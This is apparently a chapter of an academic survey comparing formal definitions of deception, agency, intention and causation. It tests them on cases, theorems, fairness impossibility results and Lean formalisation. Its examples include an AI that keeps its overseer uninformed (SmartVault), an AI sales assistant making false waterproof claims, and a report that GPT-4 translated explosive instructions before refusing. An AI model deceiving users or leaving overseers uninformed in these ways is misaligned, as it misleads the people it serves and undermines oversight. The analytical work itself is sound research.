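Most papers that propose these definitions also prove theorems about them, but not every theorem counts in a definition's favour. Some show only that a definition avoids an absurd result, which its rivals may avoid too. Others show that two definitions agree, that a test gives the right answer under certain assumptions, or that no definition can have every property people want.

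### Ruling out absurd results

A 2022 paper by Ward and colleagues proves in a few lines that an agent S has no incentive to deceive a target T about anything T sees whenever it makes a decision. S has an incentive to signal a fact only if S's incentive to influence T would disappear once T saw the fact. If T already sees the fact, showing it to T changes nothing, so the incentive to influence T cannot disappear.

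This is reassuring, but it doesn't help anyone choose, because the rival definitions pass the same test. Under the 2023 definition, T has to have a false belief, and a T that sees the truth acts on it. Under the definition based on regret, S cannot make T worse off by talking about something T can see for itself. Other properties do separate the three definitions:

| Property | 2022 | 2023 | Task regret |
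|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody deceives T about a fact that T sees | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An ally that reports truthfully over a noisy channel does not deceive | No | Yes | Yes, on average |
| A bluff can deceive a T that knows S's policy | Yes | Yes | No, on average |

Ward and colleagues proved the first entry in the 2022 column, and the rest follow from the war game, the submarine game and the definitions themselves. Researchers could publish any of these definitions with a list of requirements that it provably meets, because they choose the requirements. Readers should therefore look for natural requirements that are missing from the list.

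MacDermott and colleagues proved three such results about MEG. Multiplying the utility function by a nonzero number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the score. The score is at least 0 and at most the sum of log n_D over all decisions D, where n_D is the number of options at D. The score is 0 if the system's decisions cannot affect the utility.

The first result rules out the shortcut of skipping the fit of β and letting the model policy choose each option with probability proportional to exp(expected utility). With that shortcut, a mouse that always finds the cheese would look more goal-directed if the observer simply assigned larger payoffs. Payoffs of 1 and −1 would give an average log probability of −0.13, while payoffs of 2 and −2 would give −0.018.

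But the theorem also allows multiplication by −1, which turns a liking for cheese into a dislike. This is why MEG gives the maximum score to the mouse that always avoids the cheese. Decision theorists normally treat utility functions as interchangeable only under *positive* rescaling. The signed version of MEG meets that weaker requirement, although the theorem does not hold for it.

A more ambitious theorem in the 2022 paper is about truthful policies. S's policy is truthful about a fact if T acts as though it had seen the fact, whichever best responses the other players choose. According to the theorem, T does best when S is truthful, provided that S's decision affects T's payoff only through T's decision. The theorem holds in the war game, where T earns 1 against an honest S and 0.9 against one that always defends.

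However, the theorem needs another condition to hold in general. Suppose S knows the colour of a vault's door and whether there is a diamond inside. T sees neither, and earns 1 for guessing correctly whether the diamond is there. The probability that it is there is 0.6. If S stays silent, T guesses "diamond", as it would if it could see the door, so S's silence is truthful about the colour. T then earns 0.6 on average, but would earn 1 if S revealed whether the diamond was there. The published proof holds S's policy fixed and compares a T that sees the fact with one that does not, whereas the theorem compares different policies for S. The conclusion follows if the fact is the only thing that S could usefully tell T.

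### Two wordings of one definition

Ward and colleagues also reworded their 2022 definition to say that S has an incentive to deceive T about a fact if S has an incentive to signal the fact and S's policy is not truthful about it. They proved that the two wordings are equivalent when there are only two players. If T already decides as it would if it saw the fact, seeing the fact would not increase its utility. Any other best response gives T the same utility, so it would also be a best response if T saw the fact. S's policy is therefore truthful.

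As they point out, this argument fails with more players, because whether T learns the truth may depend on someone other than S. Suppose S is a submarine that honestly reports a minefield's location to T through a relay operator, who can pass the message on or scramble it and gets the same payoff either way. At an equilibrium where the operator passes it on, T acts as if it could see the minefield, so S has no incentive to deceive under the original wording. But scrambling the message would also be a best response for the operator, and T would then sometimes make the wrong choice. S's policy is therefore not truthful, and under the new wording S has an incentive to deceive.

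Even with two players, the agreement is weak evidence for either wording, because the second came from the first and has the same faults. For example, both wrongly imply that an honest submarine with a noisy channel has an incentive to deceive its ally.

### Recovering the right labels

The main theorem of Kenton and colleagues concerns the adaptation test. If the labels that mark decisions and utilities are erased from a game, an experimenter who applies the test will restore them all and match each decision with the right agent, provided five assumptions hold.

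The proof describes an experiment that would reveal any decision. The experimenter arranges the variables between the decision and its utility so that the payoff copies the decision, and then reverses the rule. An agent that always chooses the best policy has to switch its decision, which shows that it was making one and which utility the decision served. The experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on its inputs in any way, which is easy in a simulation but often impossible in the world, so someone testing a real system could miss an agent.

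Kenton and colleagues also assume that only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows. This assumption bears more directly on whether the definition is right, because it comes close to assuming that only agents pass the test. If a species' fur thickens over many generations as winters get colder, natural selection is adjusting the fur because of its effect on survival, so fur thickness passes the test for a decision. The theorem is compatible with concluding either that the species together with its evolution is an agent or that the case violates the assumption.

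### When a wish list has no solution

The best-known impossibility results of this kind concern fairness. In 2016, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that several reasonable requirements for fair predictions cannot all be met at once, except in special cases.

Chouldechova's version is easy to see with small numbers. Suppose a clinic screens 100 people in each of two towns for an illness that 50 people have in the first town and 20 in the second. We might want three things to be the same in both towns:

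- the share of ill people whom the test finds,
- the share of positive results that are correct, and
- the share of healthy people who get a false alarm.

Suppose the test finds 80% of the ill people in each town, 40 in the first and 16 in the second. If 80% of positive results are correct, there are 10 false alarms in the first town and 4 in the second. Those false alarms affect 20% of healthy people in the first town but only 5% in the second. Raising the second town's false alarms to 16 would make both rates 20%, but then only half of its positive results would be correct. A test that finds any ill people can meet all three requirements only if the towns have the same rate of illness or there are no false alarms.

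The proof shows that no test can meet all the requirements, but it doesn't show which one to give up. That choice depends on the relative harm of a missed illness, a needless treatment and a result that means different things in different towns.

A similar conflict arises among three requirements for a definition of deception: it should depend only on what players actually do in the game, count a knowing bluff as deception, and never count an honest mistake. In the war game, one weak S defends despite knowing it is weak, while another defends because it wrongly believes it is strong. If both always defend and T always responds in the same way, a definition based only on actual play must classify both as deception or neither.

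We must therefore drop one of the three requirements. Under the 2022 definition, some honest mistakes create an incentive to deceive. Thormann instead examines the signaller's internal workings. The 2023 definition depends on what S would do in other circumstances, but it still misclassifies the mistaken S if S would defend in all of them.

### Proving something about an informal concept

All these theorems are about exact concepts. In 1967 the logician Georg Kreisel gave an argument that seems to prove something about an informal one. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, describes its general form:

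1. Find an exact condition that is clearly sufficient for the informal concept to apply.
2. Find an exact condition that is clearly necessary for it to apply.
3. Prove that everything that meets the necessary condition also meets the sufficient one.

If all three steps succeed, the informal concept covers the same things as both exact conditions. The third step is the hardest. For example, a man over seven feet is certainly tall and a man under five feet certainly isn't, but most men are in between.

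Kreisel's example was logical validity, for sentences built with logical words such as "and", "not", "all" and "some". Smith applies the argument to inferences. Informally, an inference is valid if no interpretation of its non-logical words makes its premises true and its conclusion false. The sufficient condition is that we can derive the conclusion from the premises using the standard rules of proof. Any inference that meets this condition is valid, because each rule preserves truth.

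The necessary condition is that a valid inference has no counterexample about numbers. "Some mice like cheese, so all mice like cheese" has one if we let "mouse" mean "number" and "likes cheese" mean "is even". Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem implies that whenever there is no such counterexample, a derivation exists. The informal idea of validity therefore has an exact boundary, although nobody specified one when explaining it.

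In *From foundations to applications*, Eastaugh (2026) points out that only the third premise is a theorem, while the other two are claims about what we mean by validity. Even the theorem depends on which mathematics one accepts, because it fails if the only sets that exist are those a computer could generate.

Smith emphasises how much has to be settled before Kreisel's squeezing argument can start. The everyday idea of validity doesn't determine whether "the cup contains water" implies "the cup contains H₂O", or whether a contradiction implies everything. Bezerra and Venturi (2021) argue in *Squeezing arguments and the plurality of informal notions* that such arguments fail to single out one informal notion of validity.

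### Why computability went so well

Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026) call computability a rare and unusually successful case of explication in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*. Informally, a function is computable if a person could work out its values by following fixed rules, without ingenuity. In the 1930s, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed exact definitions that looked very different. Church used equations that define a function's values from earlier ones, and Turing used simple machines that read and write symbols on a tape. Both definitions turned out to cover the same functions, as did many later ones.

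In *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis*, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) consider even this impressive agreement weak evidence. They quote Kreisel's question, "What excludes the case of a systematic error?" Several definitions could all leave out the same thing. Logicians had already made one such mistake. For a time they thought that every computable function was primitive recursive, which means roughly that it can be computed using only loops of a length fixed in advance. In 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann found a computable function that was not primitive recursive.

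Dershowitz and Gurevich are more impressed by Turing's analysis of what a person does when calculating with pencil and paper. They try to reduce this kind of analysis to four postulates about algorithms:

- An algorithm goes through a sequence of states.
- Each state is a mathematical structure, and it makes no difference what its elements are called.
- A fixed, finite description governs the steps from one state to the next.
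- At the start, only operations that are undeniably computable are available.

They prove that any function on the natural numbers that such an algorithm computes is computable in Church's sense. Anyone who doubts the conclusion must say which postulate is wrong, which is much easier to discuss than whether a definition "feels right". But the conclusion is only as secure as the postulates. Robin Gandy, who made the first attempt at such axioms, showed that his own were delicate. According to *Practical intractability* (2012), significantly weakening them in almost any way makes every function on the natural numbers computable.

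People still disagree about whether this kind of argument proves that the exact concept matches the informal one. Smith thinks an informal proof is possible, but admits in *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* (2010) that this is a minority view. Szabo argues in *Human and Machine Computation* that mathematical proof cannot settle the matter.

Deception may have more in common with feasible computation, meaning what one can compute in practice. Computer scientists often call a computation feasible if its number of steps grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Ladha and colleagues point out that what counts as feasible depends on the field, and that in one field even reading the whole input is infeasible. An exact definition therefore captures one use of the word and excludes others. The same seems true of deception, where the rival definitions don't agree even on simple games.

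### Where a squeeze for deception breaks

A squeezing argument for deception would need a sufficient condition that everyone accepts. One candidate is that S tells T something S knows to be false in order to make T believe it, and that T believes it, acts on it and ends up worse off. A candidate for the necessary condition is that T has a false belief, or misses a true one, because of what S did. (Even this is not quite common ground, because Apollo Research also counts failed attempts.)

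The last step would be to prove that the sufficient condition holds whenever the necessary one does. This is impossible, because SmartVault is a counterexample. The overseer misses the truth because of the AI's choice of prediction, so the necessary condition holds. But the AI states nothing false and gets the same reward whatever the overseer guesses, so the sufficient condition fails.

We could try to narrow the gap by requiring intent in the necessary condition, but anyone who accepts unintended deception, as Alfred Mele does, would deny that intent is necessary. We could instead drop intent from the sufficient condition, but then philosophers who think deception has to be intentional would deny that the remaining condition is sufficient. Better mathematics won't resolve this, because the disagreement is about the concept of deception.

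Smith would advise sharpening the concept first, for example by deciding to define only intentional deception. That would settle SmartVault, but definitions would still disagree about the AI that withholds an unread intelligence report, because some require the deceiver to believe the claim is false and others require only that it not believe the claim. A squeeze might work after enough decisions of this kind, but those decisions would already have settled most of the disagreement.

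### What a proof checker certifies

Computers can now check whether a proof is correct. Mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs in the programming language Lean, and a program called a kernel checks every step. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents were very good at finding bugs in the kernel, so Lean's developers added further kernels. Under close human supervision, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote one of these and proved it consistent. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how mathematicians used this kernel to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026.

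These improvements make it very unlikely that Lean will accept a faulty proof, but they don't ensure that the statement someone proved is the one they meant. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, although nobody could prove it.

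A statement that is true but different from the intended one is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. The Xena post reports that for about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw the two together could easily have assumed it did. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) also reports that many of the informal and formal versions in this release differ in subtle or significant ways.

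Reading the statement can take a long time. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof went through. This is good evidence because mathematicians already had strong reasons to believe the theorem, and a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the formal statement false. Definitions of deception have no such theorem to check them against, so a successful proof is much weaker evidence that someone wrote them down correctly.

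The published formula for regret has its two sums in the wrong order, and Lean would not detect the error. It would certify a proof that, under the intended definition, no speaker is deceptive on average at an equilibrium where T's prior is accurate. It would also certify a proof that, under the printed formula, no speaker there is altruistic on average and any speaker who helps T on average is deceptive.

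Lean would have been more useful for the theorem that truth is best for the target. It would have rejected the published proof at the step from one policy for S to another, and the person formalizing it would have had to find the missing condition.

### What changes when proof is cheap

Until recently, few people would have bothered to write these definitions in Lean. Taylor (2026) explains in *Lean for the working mathematician* that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now have their own results checked. Definitions of deception in small games need only finite sets, probabilities and best responses, so a person could probably read the complete formal statement of each rival definition, which is hardly practical for the finite simple groups.

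The test cases are a good check that the Lean version matches the published definition. For the 2022 definition, the AI should be able to prove that SmartVault involves an incentive to deceive, and that the nuclear AI has no such incentive when the report is more likely than not to predict an attack. If it proves the opposite, there is a mistake in the translation or in the original calculation. A translation could pass all the known cases and still be wrong on others, so a person should read it too.

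Researchers could then ask the AI to prove or refute the same list of properties for every rival definition. One property might be that giving S an extra option it never uses doesn't change the verdict. A counterexample like the war game with an unused tribute would refute this for the 2022 definition. Researchers could also ask for the smallest game on which two definitions disagree, so they wouldn't have to rely on examples they happened to think of.

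This would make it much easier to find out what each definition implies and to notice any embarrassing consequences, but it would not help people decide whether the SmartVault AI deceives its overseer. An AI could produce thousands of games on which the definitions disagree, so it makes sense to ask for small ones that people can understand well enough to judge.

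## Repairing a definition after a counterexample

When a definition gives a result that seems wrong to everyone, its supporters have to change the definition, redescribe the case or accept the result. Formal definitions of deception are too recent to show how such repairs turn out, but definitions of actual causation have a longer history. Actual causation relates particular events, as when David's smoking caused his cancer, whereas "smoking causes cancer" is a general claim.

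Lawyers often use the but-for test, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw seems to be the cause, but it fails the test because the bottle would have shattered without it.

### One definition in three versions

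Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition in 2001 that applies the but-for test under altered circumstances. They revised it in 2005, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, revised it again. In every version, an event caused an outcome if

- both happened,
- the event passes the but-for test when we hold some other variables at suitable values, and
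- the cause includes nothing superfluous, so that "dropping a cigarette and sneezing" doesn't count as the cause of a fire.

The versions differ in which values are suitable:

- **2001.** Any values, provided that the event still produces the outcome under them, even if we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values.
- **2005.** The same, but the event must also still produce the outcome if we make only some of the changes.
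- **2015.** Only the values that the variables actually had.

To handle the rock-throwing example, the model has to record whose rock hit the bottle as well as who threw. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, we can suppose that Billy doesn't throw. The bottle then shatters only if Suzy throws, so her throw is a cause. Under the 2015 version, we can't change what Billy did, but we can hold fixed the fact that his rock never hit the bottle. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would then have survived, so her throw is again a cause.

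Billy's throw is not a cause under any version. If Suzy doesn't throw, whether the bottle shatters depends on Billy's throw. But when we restore the fact that his rock didn't hit the bottle, it stays intact even though he throws, which violates the proviso in the 2001 and 2005 versions. Under the 2015 version, no fact we can hold fixed makes the shattering depend on his throw.

Hopkins and Pearl found the case that led to the first revision. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B fires it, or if C loads and fires a different gun. In fact, A loads B's gun, B doesn't fire, and C shoots the prisoner. Under the 2001 version, A's loading caused the death, because if B had fired and C hadn't, the prisoner would have died only if A had loaded the gun. The 2005 version excludes this because it requires that the prisoner still die after A loads the gun when only one of those two changes is made.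 If the only change is that C doesn't fire, the prisoner lives. The 2015 version allows neither change.

The 2005 and 2015 versions also give different verdicts in other cases. In one, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin has changed their mind and never poisons it. In another, a lamp has three switches, each with three positions, and lights whenever at least two switches are in the same position. Two switches match, and the third is in a different position.

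| Candidate cause | 2001 | 2005 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Billy's throw | No | No | No |
| Loading a gun that nobody fires | Yes | No | No |
| Antidote in unpoisoned coffee | Yes | Yes | Only part of a cause |
| The switch that doesn't match | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lightning, when a dropped match would also have started the fire | Yes | Yes | Only part of a cause |

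Halpern proves that all three versions agree whenever an event passes the plain but-for test. He also proves that the 2015 version is the strictest, since any event that is part of a cause under it is a cause under the other two.

### Ways to respond

Changing a clause, as Halpern and Pearl did in 2005, can undo earlier results. Under the 2001 version, a cause is always a single event, and other researchers had relied on this when they calculated how hard it is to identify causes. Halpern and Pearl claimed that a cause was still always a single event after the revision, but Halpern showed in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) that this is false.

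A second response is to change the causal model and leave the definition alone. Adding variables for whose rock hit the bottle was one such change. Changing the model can also resolve the lamp counterexample to the 2005 version. Halpern describes two stories that fit the same equation. In the first, the lamp lights because two switches match. In the second, it lights because there is a position that no switch is in. He thinks the odd switch is a cause only in the second story. If the model has extra variables for how the lamp came on, all three versions of the definition match his judgment in both stories.

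The choice of variables can settle a moral question, such as whether someone intended a death. Suppose someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and therefore stops before reaching five other people. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention, if the model has one variable for the trolley hitting the man and another for his death, the person who diverted the trolley intended it to hit him but did not intend his death. If a single variable covers both, the person intended his death.

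Sometimes the structure of the case is not enough, so researchers add a notion of what is normal. Suppose the assassin poisons the coffee *only because* the bodyguard has added the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. All three versions of the definition imply that the antidote caused the victim to survive. They do so by imagining that the assassin poisons the coffee even though the bodyguard has not added the antidote, which contradicts the story. Halpern avoids this verdict by ignoring imagined situations that are less normal than the actual one. This approach has some independent support, since *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) reports psychologists' findings that people's judgements of causation often depend on what they consider normal.

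One can also reject the intuition behind the counterexample. When lightning and a dropped match would each have been enough to start a forest fire, many people would call each of them a cause. Under the 2015 version, each is only part of a cause. Halpern considers this an advantage because it distinguishes the case from one where the fire needed both.

The last option is to limit the definition's scope. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that their definition of intention fits ordinary usage best when an action's result is nearly certain. It implies that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the top prize, and they grant that "hopes" would be a better word. Admitting this limit is honest, but the limit is a problem for defining deception, because deceivers are often unsure whether they will succeed.

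### Telling a repair from a patch

A good repair has a reason that would make sense to someone who had never heard of the counterexample. The 2015 rule meets this standard, because when people explain why they blame Suzy and not Billy, they point out that her rock *actually* hit the bottle. The rule also shortened the definition by making the earlier versions' provisos unnecessary, and it handles the gun, antidote and lamp cases at once.

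A repaired definition often fails when someone slightly changes the counterexample. Suppose an engineer switches a train from the left track to the right one, and the tracks rejoin further on. If the model has a variable for whether each track is blocked, the 2001 and 2005 versions imply that the switch caused the train to arrive, because without the switch the train would not have arrived if the left track had been blocked. Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock replied that a blocked track is abnormal, so we should ignore that possibility.

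Now suppose both tracks really are blocked. The same versions imply that the switch caused the train *not* to arrive, because the train would have got through on the left if that track had been clear. A clear track is more normal than a blocked one, so the appeal to normality no longer helps. Under the 2015 version, the switch is not a cause in either case.

Another useful check is to add something that makes no difference to the outcome and see whether the definition's result changes. In an election that candidate A wins by 17 votes to 2, the two people who voted for B are not causes of A's victory under any version of the definition. But if we add a third candidate who gets no votes, B's two voters become causes under the 2001 and 2005 versions. The 2022 definition of deception fails the same check when we add an unused tribute to the war game.

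It is also worth looking for settings that someone can adjust after seeing the verdict. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare an agent's action with a reference set of alternatives, which the modeller chooses. In one of their examples, a philanthropist gets 1 unit of utility for each school or clinic supported, and running any programme costs 1:

- Programme 1 supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, for a utility of 8.
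- Programme 2 supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, for a utility of 6.
- Doing nothing has a utility of 0.

The philanthropist chooses programme 1. If the 5 schools were certain to get support anyway, programme 2 would be worth 9, so the philanthropist would switch. If the 4 clinics were certain to get support anyway, programme 2 would be worth only 5. With both alternatives in the reference set, the philanthropist therefore intends to support only the schools, which seems wrong. If the set contains only "do nothing", the philanthropist intends to support both.

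Another of their examples needs a larger reference set. Someone saves one person instead of two because saving two would ruin a new pair of shoes. The definition says this person intends to protect the shoes only if the set includes saving the two. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that these choices of reference set may look ad hoc, but reply that people often compare an action with doing nothing or with what society expects, so those are the natural alternatives to include. This rule is reasonable if the modeller applies it before calculating the verdict.

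### Rival definitions of intention

The 2023 definition of deception requires intent, so anyone who repairs the definition of intention changes the definition of deception too.

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) starts from the law, which recognises more than one kind of intent. A result is directly intended if it is the person's aim or a necessary means to it, and obliquely intended if it is a side effect that the person knows is virtually certain. The standard example of oblique intent is a plane owner who plants a bomb on the plane to collect the insurance, without wishing to kill the passengers.

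Ashton gives this case utilities in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021). The payout is worth 100 to the owner, and going shopping instead of planting the bomb is worth 1. The passengers' deaths have some negative value, which we can take to be −50:

- planting the bomb: 100 − 50 = 50
- going shopping: 1
- going shopping, with the payout certain anyway: 101
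- going shopping, with the deaths certain anyway: 1 − 50 = −49

If the payout were certain, the owner would go shopping instead of planting the bomb, so the owner intends to get the payout. If the deaths were certain but the payout were not, the owner would still plant the bomb, so the owner does not intend the deaths under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. Ashton adds a clause for oblique intent, which covers any side effect whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

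The legal definition also needed a repair. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of going off, the owner would not meet a simple test of virtual certainty. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, therefore proposed asking what would happen if the person's plan succeeded. Ashton's definition includes this as an alternative condition. If the insurer pays out, the bomb must have gone off and the passengers must have died, so the owner obliquely intends their deaths.

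Ashton also describes a new difficulty that this raises. A father throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause serious injury but that the fire would kill the child. Lawyers have suggested excluding results that the person acts to avoid.

Ward and colleagues' 2024 definition covers only direct intent, so it agrees with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's about the plane. The two disagree about outcomes that would have happened anyway. Suppose a recommender system earns 1 if a viewer watches what it shows. One viewer in ten falls asleep with the app running, whatever is on, and this earns the system 2. Addictive content keeps every other viewer watching, while dull content makes them leave:

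- addictive content: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1
- dull content: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2
- dull content, if the viewers who stay awake were certain to watch: 1.1

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count only the best possible outcome as intended. Their definition therefore implies that the system intends the viewer to fall asleep, which it can't influence, and doesn't intend to keep the other viewers watching. Ward and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in both cases by asking which outcomes, in which circumstances, give the agent its reason to act. They prove that under their definition an agent can intend only outcomes it believes it can influence.

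Ward and colleagues also have a behavioural version of their definition, in which a system intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would have changed how it acted. They found an awkward case when they tested GPT-4. The model translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4." Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

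They consider two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named C-4, in which case the verdict is wrong because the model of the situation was wrong. Or GPT-4 may have recognised this already, and the new wording shifted its priorities from being helpful to avoiding harm, in which case the verdict may be right. One test would be to mention C-4 without saying that the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the word itself would probably explain the change.

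### How the choice changes a verdict of deception

The disagreement about the sleeping viewer also arises for deception. Suppose an AI sales assistant tells every customer that the basic model of a phone is waterproof. Most batches are, but the current one isn't. Nine in ten customers will buy the basic model if they think it is waterproof, and otherwise buy nothing. The tenth buys the deluxe model whatever the assistant says. The assistant can't tell customers apart, and earns 1 for a basic sale and 2 for a deluxe one.

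Under the 2023 definition, the assistant intends only the best decision it could get from a customer, which is a deluxe purchase. It doesn't intend the basic sales, so it doesn't deceive the nine customers who buy a phone because of its false claim. It doesn't deceive the tenth either, because someone who would buy the phone anyway has no functional belief that it is waterproof. If we use the 2024 definition of intention instead, the assistant deceives the nine, since it would have no reason to mislead them if they were certain to buy. This verdict is clearly better, so anyone who uses the 2023 definition of deception should probably make this change.

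If the definition also counts oblique intent, whether the SmartVault AI deceives its overseer depends on how the overseer guesses. The AI doesn't directly intend any guess. But if the overseer always guesses "diamond" when the predictions are unintelligible, the AI's choice of prediction makes that guess certain. The AI therefore obliquely intends the guess, and it deceives the overseer whenever the diamond is gone. If the overseer tosses a coin instead, neither guess is nearly certain, so the AI doesn't deceive the overseer.

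It would be strange if the AI counted as innocent because of the overseer's coin. We could repair the definition by asking whether the AI obliquely intends the overseer to remain *uninformed*, which is certain either way. But then a bank's assistant that refuses to reveal someone else's balance would count as deceiving any caller who then guessed it wrongly. The repair would need a further condition, such as a duty to inform the other person.

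The same choice arises in court. Ashton reports that to win a claim for deceit in English law, the victim must show that the defendant knowingly stated something false, intending the victim to act on it, and that the victim acted on it and suffered a loss as a result. One legal scholar reads the law as requiring only oblique intent. Suppose a company inflates its sales figures to satisfy a lender, knowing that investors will almost certainly rely on them too. Under this reading, the company is liable to an investor who relies on the figures and loses money. It would not be liable if the law required direct intent.

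Definitions of harm have had the same problem as definitions of causation. In 2022, Jonathan Richens and colleagues proposed measuring harm by how much worse off an action leaves someone than a default action would have. If Suzy smashes a window that Billy would have smashed anyway, a simple comparison of this kind shows no harm. That same year, Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed asking instead whether the action *caused* an outcome worse for the person than some default level, using a version of Halpern's definition of causation. Suzy's action can then count as harmful, but the result depends on the chosen default and on any remaining faults in the definition of causation.

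### The stone soup objection

Clark Glymour and colleagues criticised this way of working in *Actual Causation: A Stone Soup Essay* (2010). They argued that a few remembered examples can't support a general definition because they are a tiny fraction of the possible cases.

The space is large even when each rule only turns several people's yes-or-no votes into a decision. With three voters there are 8 combinations of votes and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. With five voters there are 32 combinations and 2³², or about 4.3 billion, rules. More than half a million remain even if we count rules that differ only by relabelling the voters or the options once. Each rule also has up to 32 situations to judge.

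Larger cases also raise new puzzles. In one example from Glymour and colleagues, five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the last four agree and the first disagrees, the first person's choice wins. Otherwise, the majority decides. The first two vote to go and the other three to stay, so they all go.

Halpern's intuition is that the first two votes caused this result. Under the 2015 version, only the first vote is a cause, because the first person's choice would still have won if the second person had voted to stay. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, all five votes are causes, including the three votes to stay. Halpern adds variables for which part of the rule decided the result, and every version then counts both of the first two votes as causes. That may be the right model, but he chose it already knowing which verdict he wanted.

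Halpern concedes part of the objection. He knows of no convincing way to show that a definition of causation is the right one, and thinks the best anyone can do is show that it is useful. His proof that all three versions agree on but-for causes does help, because it covers every such case, however many variables it has, but it doesn't help in cases where the versions differ.

In *A Principled Approach to Defining Actual Causation* (2018), Beckers and Joost Vennekens tried to avoid relying on examples by starting from general principles. Such principles, like Dershowitz and Gurevich's postulates about algorithms, give critics specific claims to dispute. But examples still matter, because a principle that sounds obvious can have an unacceptable consequence in a case nobody has considered.

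Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, starts from the purpose of statements about causes, which he argues is to help people communicate and learn causal models efficiently. On his definition, one event caused another if the second depends on the first in some simplified version of the causal model. This is close to what Carnap wanted from an explication, because one can judge the definition by whether it serves that purpose, and not only by whether its verdicts sound right.

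Other researchers no longer look for a single correct definition. *Towards a General Framework for Actual Causation Using CP-logic* (2014) gives one general definition with adjustable parts and derives four specific definitions from it, which makes it easier to see where they differ. According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), a universal definition has still not been found, and some authors now defend pluralism, the view that there are several legitimate notions of actual causation. A pluralist could answer almost any counterexample by assigning it to a different notion, so pluralism is informative only if each definition has a stated use that people can test it against.

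## Choosing between the definitions that remain

Several definitions of deception and agency will usually pass the checks on cases, ratings and proofs. Before choosing between them, it helps to find out whether their supporters disagree about the facts or only about what a word means.

### Testing for a merely verbal dispute

William James gave the classic example of a dispute about a word, which the philosopher David Chalmers retells in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). A man walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, so that the tree always stays between them. People argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "goes round" means being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once people distinguish these two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

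Chalmers's test for such disputes has three steps:

1. Stop using the disputed word and its synonyms.
2. Look for a claim in other words that the two sides still disagree about, where settling it would settle at least part of the original dispute.
3. If there is no such claim, conclude that the dispute was probably only about the word.

When people disagree about what something *is*, he suggests giving each proposed answer its own name, as with "deception-2022" and "deception-2023".

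Suppose two engineers disagree about whether the SmartVault AI deceives its overseer. They can still say, without using the words "deceive", "mislead" or "trick", that the AI is rewarded for precise predictions, that it would get no reward for a plain statement, and that the overseer guesses wrong half the time. If they agree on all this and on what to do about it, their dispute is verbal. But if one thinks that rewarding plain statements would solve the problem, and the other expects the AI to find a new way to keep the overseer uninformed, they disagree about the AI. They can settle that disagreement by changing the reward and seeing what happens.

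The test also works for agency. AlphaGo's frozen network counts as an agent under Orseau and colleagues' definition but not under the adaptation test. Both sides can agree that its weights are fixed, that "it wants to win at Go" predicts its moves, and that it would keep playing the same way if the rules changed. They don't seem to disagree about any other facts. But people who disagree about whether a language model is an agent may also disagree about how it would behave, for example whether it would change its plan after reading that a command now deletes files.

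People can also agree on a sentence only because they understand it differently, as Chalmers points out. Two companies might both say that their assistants do not deceive, when one means that its assistant never says anything that contradicts its own beliefs and the other means that its assistant never leaves users worse informed. Anyone comparing the two products would need to know which meaning each company had in mind.

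The test can fail when the banned word is basic. If a language had only one moral word, for example, banning it would leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement. Deception is unlikely to be so basic, because every definition so far explains it in other terms. But the dispute may move to one of those terms, such as "intends", and the two sides would then have to repeat the test. They might ask whether the AI in the nuclear command system would have to act differently if the human were certain to hold fire, or would be indifferent between acting differently and acting the same.

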